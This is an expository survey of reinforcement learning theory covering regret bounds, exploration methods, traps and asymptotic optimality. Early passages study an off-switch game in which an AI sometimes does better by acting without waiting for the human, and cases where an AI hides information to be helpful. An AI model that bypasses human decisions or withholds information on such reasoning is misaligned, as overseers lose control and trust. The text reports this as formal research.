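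In the simplest case, the best AI gives the human more information. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that scores 1 point if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the human should not run the experiment, and both sides get 0. With a log, the human can run it only when the installation succeeded, and both sides get 0.5 on average, so the best AI turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI with no private information never needs to hide anything to reach the best result.

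An AI that knows something the human doesn't may need to hide some information to be helpful. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the AI can tell which of them are compatible with the other software. If the AI can't send a message, its best option is to leave the incompatible versions off the list. A human who knows this policy learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. The AI wouldn't need to hide versions if messages took no time and were always understood, but real messages take time and people can misunderstand them.

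Emmons and colleagues find two more reasons for an AI with the same goal as the human to hide information. It may present a false choice to learn what the human prefers, or simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes. In their example, one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which option is better. With the choice formula above and β = 1, the human earns 3.93 points on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the manual leads to more mistakes when the difference is small.

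### Switching off an AI that knows something else

Private information also affects whether an AI should let a human switch it off. In the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide. If it has the same goal as a rational human who knows everything it knows, it can always wait without losing anything. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is not always true when each side knows something the other doesn't.

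In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
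| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Their average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the highest they can reach without communicating. If the AI could tell the human which type of code it had, it could always wait and they would average 2.

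Partial remedies can backfire. Garber and colleagues construct games in which, under the best policies, the AI waits less often when the human has more information or the AI has less. Letting the AI send more messages can have the same effect, unless it can communicate everything it has observed.

These results assume that the game has a single round, the human is rational and asking does not reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such games arise in practice. They also warn that the payoff may not include everything the human cares about. If so, an AI that acts without asking could maximize the payoff and still do something the human would have stopped.

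## What is proved when there are too many states to visit

In these games, the AI had to act without information the human had. An agent that sees the whole state and receives the correct reward can still have a simpler problem, because there may be more states than it can ever visit.

### How long a table takes

Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how the number of states slows down an agent that keeps a table. Their algorithm, UCRL2, counts how often each action has led from one state to another. From these counts it derives a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability. It then picks the most favorable MDP within these ranges and follows the best policy for that MDP until its visits to some state-action pair have doubled. If the chosen MDP was accurate, the agent earns a high reward. If not, the agent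 has visited a part of the environment it knew little about, and the new data narrow the ranges.

With high probability, the regret after T steps is at most on the order of

D · S · √(A · T)

Leike quotes this bound for S states, A actions and a diameter D (the average travel time between the two states furthest apart). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the regret after T steps can never exceed T. The bound is therefore uninformative until it falls below T, which happens after D² · S² · A steps.

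For an environment with a diameter of 100, a million states and 4 actions, the bound guarantees nothing for the first 100² × 1,000,000² × 4 = 4 × 10¹⁶ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. At 60 steps a second, that is about 21 million years. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the constant as 34, and including it and the logarithm raises the figure to more than a trillion years.

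Auer and colleagues also show that for any algorithm there is an MDP in which the regret is at least on the order of √(D · S · A · T). This lower bound is needed because a weak guarantee for one algorithm doesn't prove that learning must take this long. The example MDP consists of many copies of a two-state machine, with a single action in one copy slightly better than all the others. To find it, the agent has to try every action in every copy many times. Leaving aside constants and technical conditions, the lower bound stays close to the maximum regret for the first D · S · A steps. With the numbers above, that is 4 × 10⁸ steps, or 77 days.

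Later work has narrowed the gap between 77 days and 21 million years. The algorithm in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) has a bound that becomes informative after about 200,000 years in this example. The algorithm must be given the bias span, the largest difference that the starting state can make to the total reward under the best policy (here assumed to be 100). If the environment is also deterministic, the figure falls to about 77 days.

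Some of this time would be needed even if the agent didn't have to travel between states. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) studies an agent that can sample the result of any action in any state on demand. To come within ε of the best average reward, the agent needs on the order of S · A · D / ε² samples. For ε = 0.1 that is 4 × 10¹⁰ samples, or 21 years at 60 a second. The paper also proves that no method that fixes the number of samples for each state in advance can do better in the worst case.

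A million states is very few for a video game. The Atari console's memory allows up to 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that the memory and the joystick input determine what happens next, so these are full MDP states. Even if only one in 10²⁹⁰ of them ever occurred in play, visiting each of those once, at 60 a second, would take almost a billion years.

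Programs have nevertheless learned to play these games. Leike reports that the deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a neural network, reached 75 percent of a human tester's performance in 29 of 49 games. Since it saw only a negligible fraction of the possible states, it must have applied what it learned in some states to others. This is called generalization, and every guarantee for it depends on an assumption about how states are related.

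### Sharing estimates between states

Function approximation replaces the table with a formula. In the linear version, a designer describes each state and action by a list of numbers, called features, and the agent learns one weight for each feature. The estimated Q-value is the weighted sum of the features. If the features of a robot's situation are its battery charge and its distance from the nearest wall, two weights provide an estimate for every position in every building. Each new experience changes the weights and so changes all the estimates.

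The choice of features can matter as much as the type of formula. Machado and colleagues describe a linear method whose hand-designed features allowed it to match DQN in several Atari games. Leike attributes this to the features being similar to those DQN's neural network learns.

Sharing also makes it harder to prove that the estimates converge. Several linear methods converge if they estimate the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy while the agent follows another, and Leike notes that convergence is harder to achieve for such methods. We also can't infer much from convergence about how much reward the agent loses on the way. Bounding that loss requires an assumption about the environment.

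### The price of smoothness

One natural assumption is that nearby states behave similarly. *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner and Ryabko, 2013) describes each state by n numbers between 0 and 1. If the agent takes the same action in two states, the expected rewards may differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the states, and the same limit applies to the next-state probabilities. Roughly, this means nearby states call for similar actions.

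Their algorithm cuts the range of each number into k pieces, treats each of the resulting kⁿ cells as a single state, and runs a variant of UCRL2 on them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

kⁿ · √T + T / k

The first term is the regret from learning about all the cells. The second is the regret from treating different states in the same cell as identical. Smaller cells reduce the second term but increase the first. The two are equal when k is T to the power 1/(2n+2), and the regret then grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2).

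| Numbers that describe a state (n) | Exponent | Pieces per number after a million steps (k) | Regret after a million steps | Steps until the average regret falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32 | 31,600 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 1.9 | 534,000 | 10²² |

A robot arm with just five joints needs ten numbers to describe its five angles and five speeds. Even after a million steps, the best choice is to cut each number's range into only about two pieces, and the bound allows more than half of the maximum regret.

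The algorithm learns in one continuous run without resets, but it must be given L and an upper bound on the bias span. Ortner and Ryabko also assume that the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state, which rules out traps that permanently lower that average. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reach the same exponent without this assumption for an agent that can consult a mentor.

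Ortner and Ryabko's lower bound on regret is only on the order of √T, or 1,000 after a million steps, which leaves open whether a better algorithm could reduce regret. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs* (2024) proves a much higher lower bound for a broader class of problems, in which a small change in the state or action can change the next state, but only to a nearby one. Over K episodes, regret must grow at least as fast as K to the power (d+1)/(d+2), where d is the total number of state and action dimensions. With d = 10, that is about 316,000 after a million episodes.

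In this class the regret can also grow exponentially with the horizon, because small differences can multiply and make a whole episode unpredictable, even if the environment is smooth at every step. If each step can double the distance between two runs, first actions that differ by 0.001 can lead to results about one unit apart ten steps later.

The exponent is smaller in smoother environments. *Local Linearity* (2024) gives an exponent of (ν+2d)/(2ν+2d), where a higher ν means a smoother environment. For d = 10 and ν = 10, this is 3/4. If each episode consisted of a single decision, the exponent would be 2/3, and whether the same rate is possible for longer episodes is an open question.

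Many environments are not smooth. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) notes that a sudden jump in the reward usually produces a jump in the value of states. For example, a robot at the edge of a cliff may be safe in one position but not in another a millimeter away. The paper requires only the expected future value to be smooth, a weaker condition that randomness can help satisfy. If the robot's wheels slip randomly, its chance of falling is almost the same from both positions.

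Smoothness also depends on how the states are encoded. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, an encoding that uses only size places two very different cases next to each other.

### Linear structure and the eluder dimension

With a suitable linear structure, the bound does not depend on the number of states. In a linear mixture MDP, each transition probability is a weighted sum of d known components, and the agent only has to learn the d weights.

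*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear Mixture MDPs of Bounded Span* (2024) uses an example with two states, one of which gives a reward. Each action is a string of d − 1 plus and minus signs, and one secret string has the best chance of reaching the rewarding state. With d = 21 there are about a million strings. Unlike in the hidden combination lock, where a wrong code gave no hint about which digits were correct, every correct sign slightly raises the chance of success, so the agent can learn each sign separately. In the worst case, regret is still at least on the order of d · √(span · T), but the exponent of T remains 1/2 however large d is. *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces* (2024) reports that an existing algorithm achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the relative values of states are linear in the features.

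The eluder dimension extends this idea to other kinds of formulas. It measures how often new data can surprise an agent. More precisely, it is the length of the longest sequence of situations where, at each step, two candidate formulas can nearly agree on all earlier situations and still clearly disagree on the next. For a table, the sequence can include every combination of state and action, because no entry contains information about another. For a weighted sum of d features, its length is about d, up to logarithmic factors. *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces* cites a regret bound that depends on this dimension, the bias span and the number of clearly different candidates, but not on the number of states. The Bellman eluder dimension applies the same measure to the errors that remain when candidate Q-values are put into the equation behind Q-learning.

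### Why a good representation is not enough

A set of features can represent the correct values well and still be of little help in finding them. Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang proved this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). A game with 20 choices between left and right illustrates the idea. Each sequence of choices leads to a different state, and only one of the roughly one million sequences earns a reward, which is 1.

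Suppose a designer gives every state and action its own random list of 1,000 features, scaled so that the squares of the entries add up to 1. Multiplying two different lists entry by entry and adding the results almost certainly gives a number between −0.25 and 0.25. If the agent's weights at each step match the features of the correct choice, its estimates are therefore within 0.25 of the correct values everywhere, and it would play perfectly.

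But the features contain no information about which sequence earns the reward, so the agent needs about half a million attempts for an even chance of finding it, just as it would without them. A linear mixture MDP avoids this problem because its structure covers the transitions as well as the values of the best policy, so experience with one action provides information about the others.

### An agent smaller than its world

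Most of these guarantees also require that the agent's table, weights or list of candidates can represent the truth. Leike handles infinite state spaces by assuming an infinite list of candidate environments that includes the real one. The ideal agent AIXI, for example, considers every environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer can run AIXI, so no environment on its list can contain AIXI.

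In their 2024 big world hypothesis, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton make the opposite assumption, that the world is bigger than the agent, which may therefore be unable to store the best policy. On this view, the agent should keep adjusting an approximate policy to its current surroundings, which researchers call tracking, instead of converging to a fixed one.

An agent walks down a long corridor where the left door is correct for 100 rooms, then the right door for the next 100, and so on. All rooms look alike, and the agent can remember only one preferred door. It is correct half the time if it never changes its preference, and about 99 percent of the time if it switches after every mistake. The corridor never changes, and an agent with enough memory could store a map and stop learning. The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires learning rates that shrink towards zero, but with such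 rates, an agent that remembers only one door would eventually react too slowly to each new stretch.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), the journal version of the earlier paper, proves a regret bound for a modified UCRL2 in environments that actually change. If the MDP changes ℓ times, the regret is at most on the order of ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · D · S · √A. This bound is useful when changes are rare, but if they occur at a constant rate, ℓ is proportional to T and the bound grows linearly with T.

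Earlier formal versions of the big world hypothesis set an explicit limit on the agent's memory or computation. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to enforce, and that they make it hard to study what happens as agents grow. They instead make the agent part of its environment. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on its current color and those of its eight neighbors. Patterns on this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite region can contain an agent. The agent receives observations and acts through the region's boundary. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that it then faces a POMDP with infinitely many states, and that the size of its region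 limits what it can do, however large that region is.

This shows that the agent is always smaller than its world, but not that it has to keep learning. For that step, Lewandowski and colleagues introduce a goal they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior, given past behavior)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behavior. An agent that repeats one action forever scores low because its behavior is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent scores high only if its behavior is complex but predictable from experience.

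No program can compute K in general, so the practical version uses prediction errors. It compares a predictor that has stopped learning with one that continues, and the score is how much continued learning reduces the error. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this goal is limited by its capacity and performs suboptimally if it stops learning. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because without learning the two predictors are identical and the score is zero.

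The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that maximize ordinary reward. The robot on six squares could be part of a vast world and still store its four correct moves, stop learning and lose no reward. Whether an agent needs to keep learning depends on how much of the world matters for its reward and how well its memory can summarize that part. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent capable of sustaining high interactivity could also learn to maximize reward.

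Their experiment doesn't test that suggestion, because the agent observes only its own actions and has no external task. Linear networks sustained their interactivity and improved with more layers. Nonlinear networks collapsed, perhaps because long training can reduce a network's ability to learn.

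## What is proved about random exploration such as epsilon-greedy

Algorithms such as UCRL2 steer the agent towards parts of the environment where it has little data. Many practical agents instead use *myopic exploration*, which adds random noise to single actions without planning how to gather information. The main example is epsilon-greedy, which is easy to program and works well in many tasks but can fail in an environment with only ten states.

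### A reward ten steps away

Suppose an agent starts each episode at one end of a chain of ten states. In every state it can move forward, which loses 0.001 points, or turn back, which loses nothing but rules out reaching the far end in that episode. The tenth forward move earns 1 point. The agent has learned that moving forward loses points but has never reached the end, so it rates turning back higher in every state.

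An epsilon-greedy agent takes the worse-looking action with probability ε/A, where A is the number of actions. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, that is 5 percent. The chance of ten forward moves in a row is then 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. At one episode a second, the agent would need about 300,000 years on average to find the reward. A larger ε helps, but even an agent that acts entirely at random succeeds in only one episode in 1,024, and each additional step halves that chance.

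Random exploration can need exponentially many episodes even when no action is penalized. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, study a chain where every reward is zero except at the far end. Until the agent first gets there, all its estimates stay at zero and it chooses at random. With S states, it needs at least 2^(S−1) − 1 episodes on average, or 1,023 for a chain of eleven states. This holds for any set of features, because the agent has only zero rewards to generalize from.

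The hard part is reaching the states. An agent that could try any action in any state on demand would need only 20 tries in the ten-state chain, one for each action in each state. It would need more if outcomes were random, but *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the number still grows only in proportion to the number of states, up to logarithmic factors. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) gives a much weaker guarantee for an epsilon-greedy agent that has to travel to each state. The guaranteed frequency of visits to a state shrinks exponentially with the number of steps needed to reach it.

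Every algorithm needs an exponential number of episodes in the hidden combination lock. An agent in the chain, however, sees every state and can reach the end quickly if it plans its exploration.

### Optimism and Thompson sampling

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares several methods on a similar problem. A diver starts in the upper left corner of an N-by-N grid, and each move leads one row down and either left or right. A chest in the lower right corner contains, with equal probability, a treasure that adds 1 point or a bomb that subtracts 1 point. The diver can open the chest only by moving right every time, and each of those moves subtracts 0.01/N points. Each cell has two buttons, and the diver has to press one to find out which moves right.

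Optimism, the principle behind UCRL2, means acting as if the best possibility consistent with the data were true. A simpler way to do this is to rank actions by upper confidence bound, the highest value still plausible given the data, instead of by average reward so far. This bound is high for rarely tried actions and falls as evidence accumulates. An optimistic diver assumes that the chest contains treasure and moves right wherever it knows the correct button. In each episode it learns the correct button in at least one more cell on the way, so it opens the chest within N episodes, and it never goes back if it finds a bomb.

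In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible environment at random, using the probability it assigns to each, and follows the best policy for that environment. In about half of all episodes, the diver draws an environment where the chest holds treasure, and it heads right for the whole episode. It needs at most about 2N episodes on average. The diver must keep the same draw throughout an episode. If it drew again at every step, it would have to draw "treasure" N times in a row, and its chance of reaching the chest would again be 1 in 2^N.

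A diver that looks for information only one step ahead may never explore further. Once it knows what the buttons in the first cell do, moving right incurs a penalty and reveals nothing immediately.

| Method | Episodes needed | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, or seeking information one step ahead | may never succeed | – | – |
| Random noise added to greedy actions | at least about 2^N | 1,024 | 10¹⁵ |
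| Thompson sampling | about 2N | 20 | 100 |
| Optimism | at most N | 10 | 50 |

Planned exploration is fast here because the grid has only N² cells. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that every algorithm needs about A^T / 2 episodes in some deterministic environment with A actions and T steps. Optimism gives no advantage in such an environment because each sequence of actions can lead to a different state, as in the earlier game with 20 choices between left and right.

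Optimism is also hard to compute when a neural network replaces the table, because the agent has to find the most favorable set of estimates that still fits the data. Osband and colleagues therefore approximate Thompson sampling. Their agent adds random noise to its past data, fits its estimates to the noisy data, and acts greedily on them for a whole episode. They prove that the tabular version's regret, averaged over the environments the agent considers possible, grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. The versions that generalize between states have only experimental support.

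### When random exploration is enough

Random exploration works well when actions have no delayed effects. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, and each choice affects only the next payout. After t rounds, an epsilon-greedy agent has tried each of A machines at least about εt/A times, so all its payout estimates improve. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves that with a suitable ε, regret after T rounds grows no faster than A^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the bound for ten machines and a million rounds is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for methods with a √(A · T) bound.

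Most problems lie somewhere between a row of slot machines and the chain. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, measure where a problem lies by asking how easily an exploring agent can discover that its current policy π is not the best. With a table, their *myopic exploration gap* is the largest value of

α = (V(π′) − V(π)) / √c

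over all alternative policies π′. V is the expected reward per episode. The number c, called the exploration radius, is at least 1 and measures how rarely the exploring agent sees what it needs to compare the two policies. If c is 20, for example, the agent encounters every relevant combination of state and action at least one twentieth as often as it would by following π or π′ without noise. The alternative doesn't have to be the best policy. A small improvement nearby can produce a larger gap than a big improvement far away.

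In the ten-state chain, if the agent currently turns back everywhere, the only better policy is to move forward every time. The exploration radius is 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, and α is about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Dann and colleagues prove that if all policies worse than a chosen standard have a gap of at least α, the agent's greedy policy falls below that standard in at most on the order of

H² · d / α²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the Bellman eluder dimension, which for a table is at most the number of states times the number of actions. The theorem assumes that the agent's formulas can represent the correct Q-values and the result of every update exactly.

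Their lower bound is on the order of S/α² for problems with S states, so the dependence on α cannot be improved. The proof uses a chain in which leaving early earns a small, certain reward, while staying to the end earns 1 point with probability 3/8. The agent starts with one sample of every action in every state. With probability 5/8, its sample of the final reward is 0, and it concludes that leaving is better. To correct this, it needs a second sample, which takes about (A/ε)^H episodes in a chain of H steps. The factor S comes from using many copies of the chain.

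For epsilon-greedy, α is never smaller than (ε/A)^(H/2) times the difference in value between the best policy and the current one. The corresponding limit on c is (A/ε)^H. (The paper's corollary prints the inverse, (ε/A)^H, but c cannot be less than 1 and the proof gives the larger number.) The gap can be much larger than this worst case under several conditions:

- Random exploration reaches every state and action often.
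- The choice of action has little effect on the next state.
- Small rewards along the way point towards the goal.

The table uses their formulas to calculate 1/α², the factor by which the gap α raises the number of episodes, for problems with ten steps, two actions and ε = 0.1. In these problems, the current policy earns half a point less than the best one.

| Problem | 1/α² |
|---|---|
| Reward only at the end | 4 × 10¹³ |
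| Additional reward of 0.05 every five steps | at most 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| Additional reward of 0.05 every two steps | at most 160,000 |
| Actions change the probability of any next state by a factor of at most 1.1 | at most 210 |
| Actions do not affect the next state | at most 80 |

Frequent rewards don't always help. In one of the paper's grids, a trail of small rewards leads away from the goal. The agent quickly learns to follow the trail, but then the only way to improve is to take the full route to the goal, and α is as small as it would be without the trail.

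The best ε also depends on the problem. If the agent has to deviate from its current policy up to h times in a row to find an improvement, and ε is chosen to suit h, regret over T episodes grows at most as T to the power (h+1)/(h+2). This exponent is 2/3 for h = 1, as in a bandit problem, and 11/12 for h = 10.

Success with epsilon-greedy may also come from the agent's initial estimates rather than random moves. Dann and colleagues show this with a branching path where only one sequence of choices earns a point. They change the rewards so that the agent receives 1 point for the correct first choice and loses it at the first later mistake. Each policy's total reward is unchanged, so α is too. But if all estimates start at 0, untried actions look better than known mistakes, and the agent finds the path after on the order of H/ε episodes. If they start at −1, untried actions look as bad as known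 mistakes, and the agent needs at least about 2^(H−2) episodes. With H = 50 steps and ε = 0.1, the agent needs a few hundred episodes when estimates start at 0 and at least about 3 × 10¹⁴ when they start at −1.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that bounds based on the myopic exploration gap are often too large to be informative for real benchmarks, and they propose another measure, the effective horizon. The gap explains why some problems are easy for random exploration, but it is a poor predictor of how many episodes a given game will take.

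### Rare events and long detours

All these results assume an MDP that resets after each episode. Outside MDPs, epsilon-greedy can fail to ever discover a feature of its environment, even if it never stops exploring. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t, in an environment with a regularity visible only at exponentially rare moments.

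Suppose an action has a special effect only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores at these steps with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Over an infinite lifetime it makes infinitely many random moves, but on average only one of them falls on one of these steps. There is a 29 percent chance that none does. After the first ten opportunities, the agent has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever exploring at a later one.

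With slower decay, the same problem occurs for rarer events. If the agent explores with probability 1/log₂ t, it explores at infinitely many of the steps above. But at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, its probabilities are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. In a finite MDP, the agent can avoid this by reducing ε as it visits each state more often, as Singh and colleagues do, but visit counts are useless if no situation ever repeats exactly.

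A constant ε would produce infinitely many tries at every rare moment, but a single exploratory action may reveal nothing. Leike gives an example in which an agent can stay where it is for a small steady reward or take a long path with no rewards along the way. The path may lead to something at least twice as valuable, even after discounting, or it may be closed, and the agent can find out only by walking all the way. Because the path may open at any time, the agent has to keep checking it.

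The path in this example is as long as the agent's discount horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards count for less than some small share of the total. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a share of 1 percent, the horizon is 44 steps. If the path requires the worse-looking of two actions at every step, an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷ of completing it on each attempt. Leike therefore advises exploring for a whole discount horizon at a time instead of one step, and notes that random moves had already proved inadequate in games with delayed rewards such as Montezuma's Revenge.

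Thompson sampling can follow this advice. The agent draws a possible environment, follows the best policy for it for one discount horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position if the true environment is among its candidates. If the drawn environment overestimates the rewards, the agent receives less than predicted and that candidate becomes less probable. If it underestimates them, the agent may learn nothing at first. But the true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it or others with equally good policies, and the higher rewards it then receives make the candidates that underestimated them less probable.

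An agent that only maximizes expected reward according to its beliefs, as AIXI does, lacks this guarantee. Leike cites a proof by Laurent Orseau that such an agent can eventually keep its current policy because it decides that another detour isn't worth the expected loss. If the path opens after that, the agent won't discover it.

### Exploring for information

An agent can also measure directly how much it expects to learn. Entropy measures its uncertainty about which environment it is in, and is 1 bit when two candidates are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain. A plan's expected information gain is how much this entropy will fall on average if the agent carries out the plan. In the tiger problem, we can treat the tiger's two possible positions as the candidates. Listening once changes their probabilities from 50–50 to 85–15, so the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.61, a gain of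 0.39 bits.

Seeking information is different from seeking surprises. Watching random static does not help the agent tell one candidate environment from another, so the expected information gain is zero, even though the static is always unpredictable. Leike notes that an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations gets distracted by such noise.

Two theoretical agents combine information gain with the pursuit of reward. BayesExp explores for a whole discount horizon if the largest information gain it can expect in that time exceeds a threshold that slowly falls towards zero. Otherwise it takes one step that maximizes expected reward. Inq considers bursts of exploration of different lengths and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. If the initial uncertainty is finite, there is only a finite amount to learn, and both agents explore less and less as they learn it. They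 can also time their exploration, because an agent that thinks something special might happen at step 65,536 can expect to learn more by exploring then than at an ordinary step.

Cohen and colleagues describe information-based methods as among the few known methods that can learn environments in general. Upper confidence bounds have no obvious extension to environments that may not be finite MDPs. BayesExp approaches optimal performance on average over time. Inq does so at every step in the limit, if it discounts future rewards by a constant factor or in a similar way.

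*MaxInfoRL* (2024) analyzes a simpler, practical variant of epsilon-greedy for bandit problems. With probability ε, the agent picks the option with the most uncertain estimate instead of a random one. Otherwise, it picks the option with the highest estimate. This avoids wasting exploratory moves on options whose values are already well estimated.

The theoretical agents are much further from practical use, because they have to maintain beliefs about every candidate environment and plan ahead in all of them. Their guarantees also hold only in the limit, and Leike considers concrete bounds on the learning time impossible for environments this general. An agent whose exploration has led it into a trap still counts as optimal if it acts as well as it can from there.

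## What is proved about environments with mistakes that cannot be undone

A single irreversible choice can make it impossible for any learning algorithm to do well in every possible environment. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. One leads to Heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does after the first press. The left button leads to Heaven in one possible environment, and the right button does in the other. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and Leike credits a version of it to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter.

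Both environments look the same before the first press, so the agent presses the left button with the same probability p in both. Its expected regret over T steps is:

- (1 − p) · T if the left button leads to Heaven
- p · T if the right button leads to Heaven

These add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the two environments, and no policy can guarantee a better result than a coin toss would. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, point out that this holds even if the agent knows everything except which button is which.

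If the agent could leave Hell and choose again, it would lose only a point or two, however long it lived. Because it can't leave, it loses another point at every step. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that makes regret grow at least in proportion to time once the agent has reached it. A state can be a trap without being fatal. If a door locks behind the agent and lowers its reward from 1 to 0.99 per step, the regret after a million steps is 10,000.

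### Why optimism leads into traps

Optimism, or acting as if the most favorable possibility were true, works well when mistakes do little harm, because an agent that expects too much soon finds out and corrects its estimate. The correction helps only if the agent can still use what it has learned.

Suppose an agent has one familiar button that gives 0.5 points per press and ten buttons it has never tried. Unknown to the agent, each untried button has a 90 percent chance of doing nothing and a 10 percent chance of destroying the agent. An optimistic agent starts trying them because, in the most favorable environment it considers possible, pressing one gives 1 point at every step from then on. If it tries all ten, it has a 65 percent chance of being destroyed, with nothing to gain. If all ten were harmless, it would forgo only 5 points by trying each once.

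A pessimistic agent would be safe here because it would press only the familiar button. But it would also miss any button that gave more reward, and pessimism doesn't help in Heaven or Hell, where both buttons are unfamiliar.

Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assumption. Osband and Van Roy list several conditions that researchers place on the environment. One of the loosest allows irreversible moves, provided that every policy eventually leads into the same set of states and the agent can move between any two of them. Another approach divides time into episodes, but if the environment doesn't really reset between them, the bound may compare the agent only with the best policy from the state where each episode begins. An agent that falls into a trap in the first episode then has no regret in later ones, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed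 for low regret in a sufficiently broad class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### How an agent in a trap can be optimal

Since no agent can have low regret in every environment, some theorists require only that it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it is. Let h be the agent's history, V*(h) the highest expected discounted reward it could still obtain after h, and V(h) what its own policy obtains. Both are scaled so that the maximum reward at every future step gives a value of 1. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced two versions of this requirement in 2011:

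- An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V*(h) − V(h) shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every environment that a program could simulate.
- An agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this difference over all steps so far shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every such environment.

The weak version allows an agent to keep making mistakes if they become rare enough. Leike describes two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. An agent pulls the worse one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, it falls short of the best value by at least 0.1 at each of these steps, however late they come, which violates the strong condition. But there are only 20 such steps in the first million, and they keep getting rarer, so the average shortfall shrinks to zero.

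Both definitions measure the best possible value from the agent's current history, not from the start. In Hell, V*(h) and V(h) are both 0, so the agent counts as optimal. Plaut and colleagues consider this standard unsuitable for high-stakes uses, because driving well after a crash does not make up for it.

### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

Asymptotic optimality does not account for the harm of falling into a trap, but Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that achieves it must take dangerous risks. They make one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven", which is that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, if its rewards alternate between 1 and 0, its value with a discount factor of 0.9 never exceeds 0.53.

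Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For an event to be *accessible infinitely often*, there must be:

1. a situation that a program can recognize and that occurs infinitely often;
2. a computable policy that the agent could follow from there;
3. a fixed number of steps;
4. a fixed probability ε, greater than zero, with which following the policy for that many steps causes the event.

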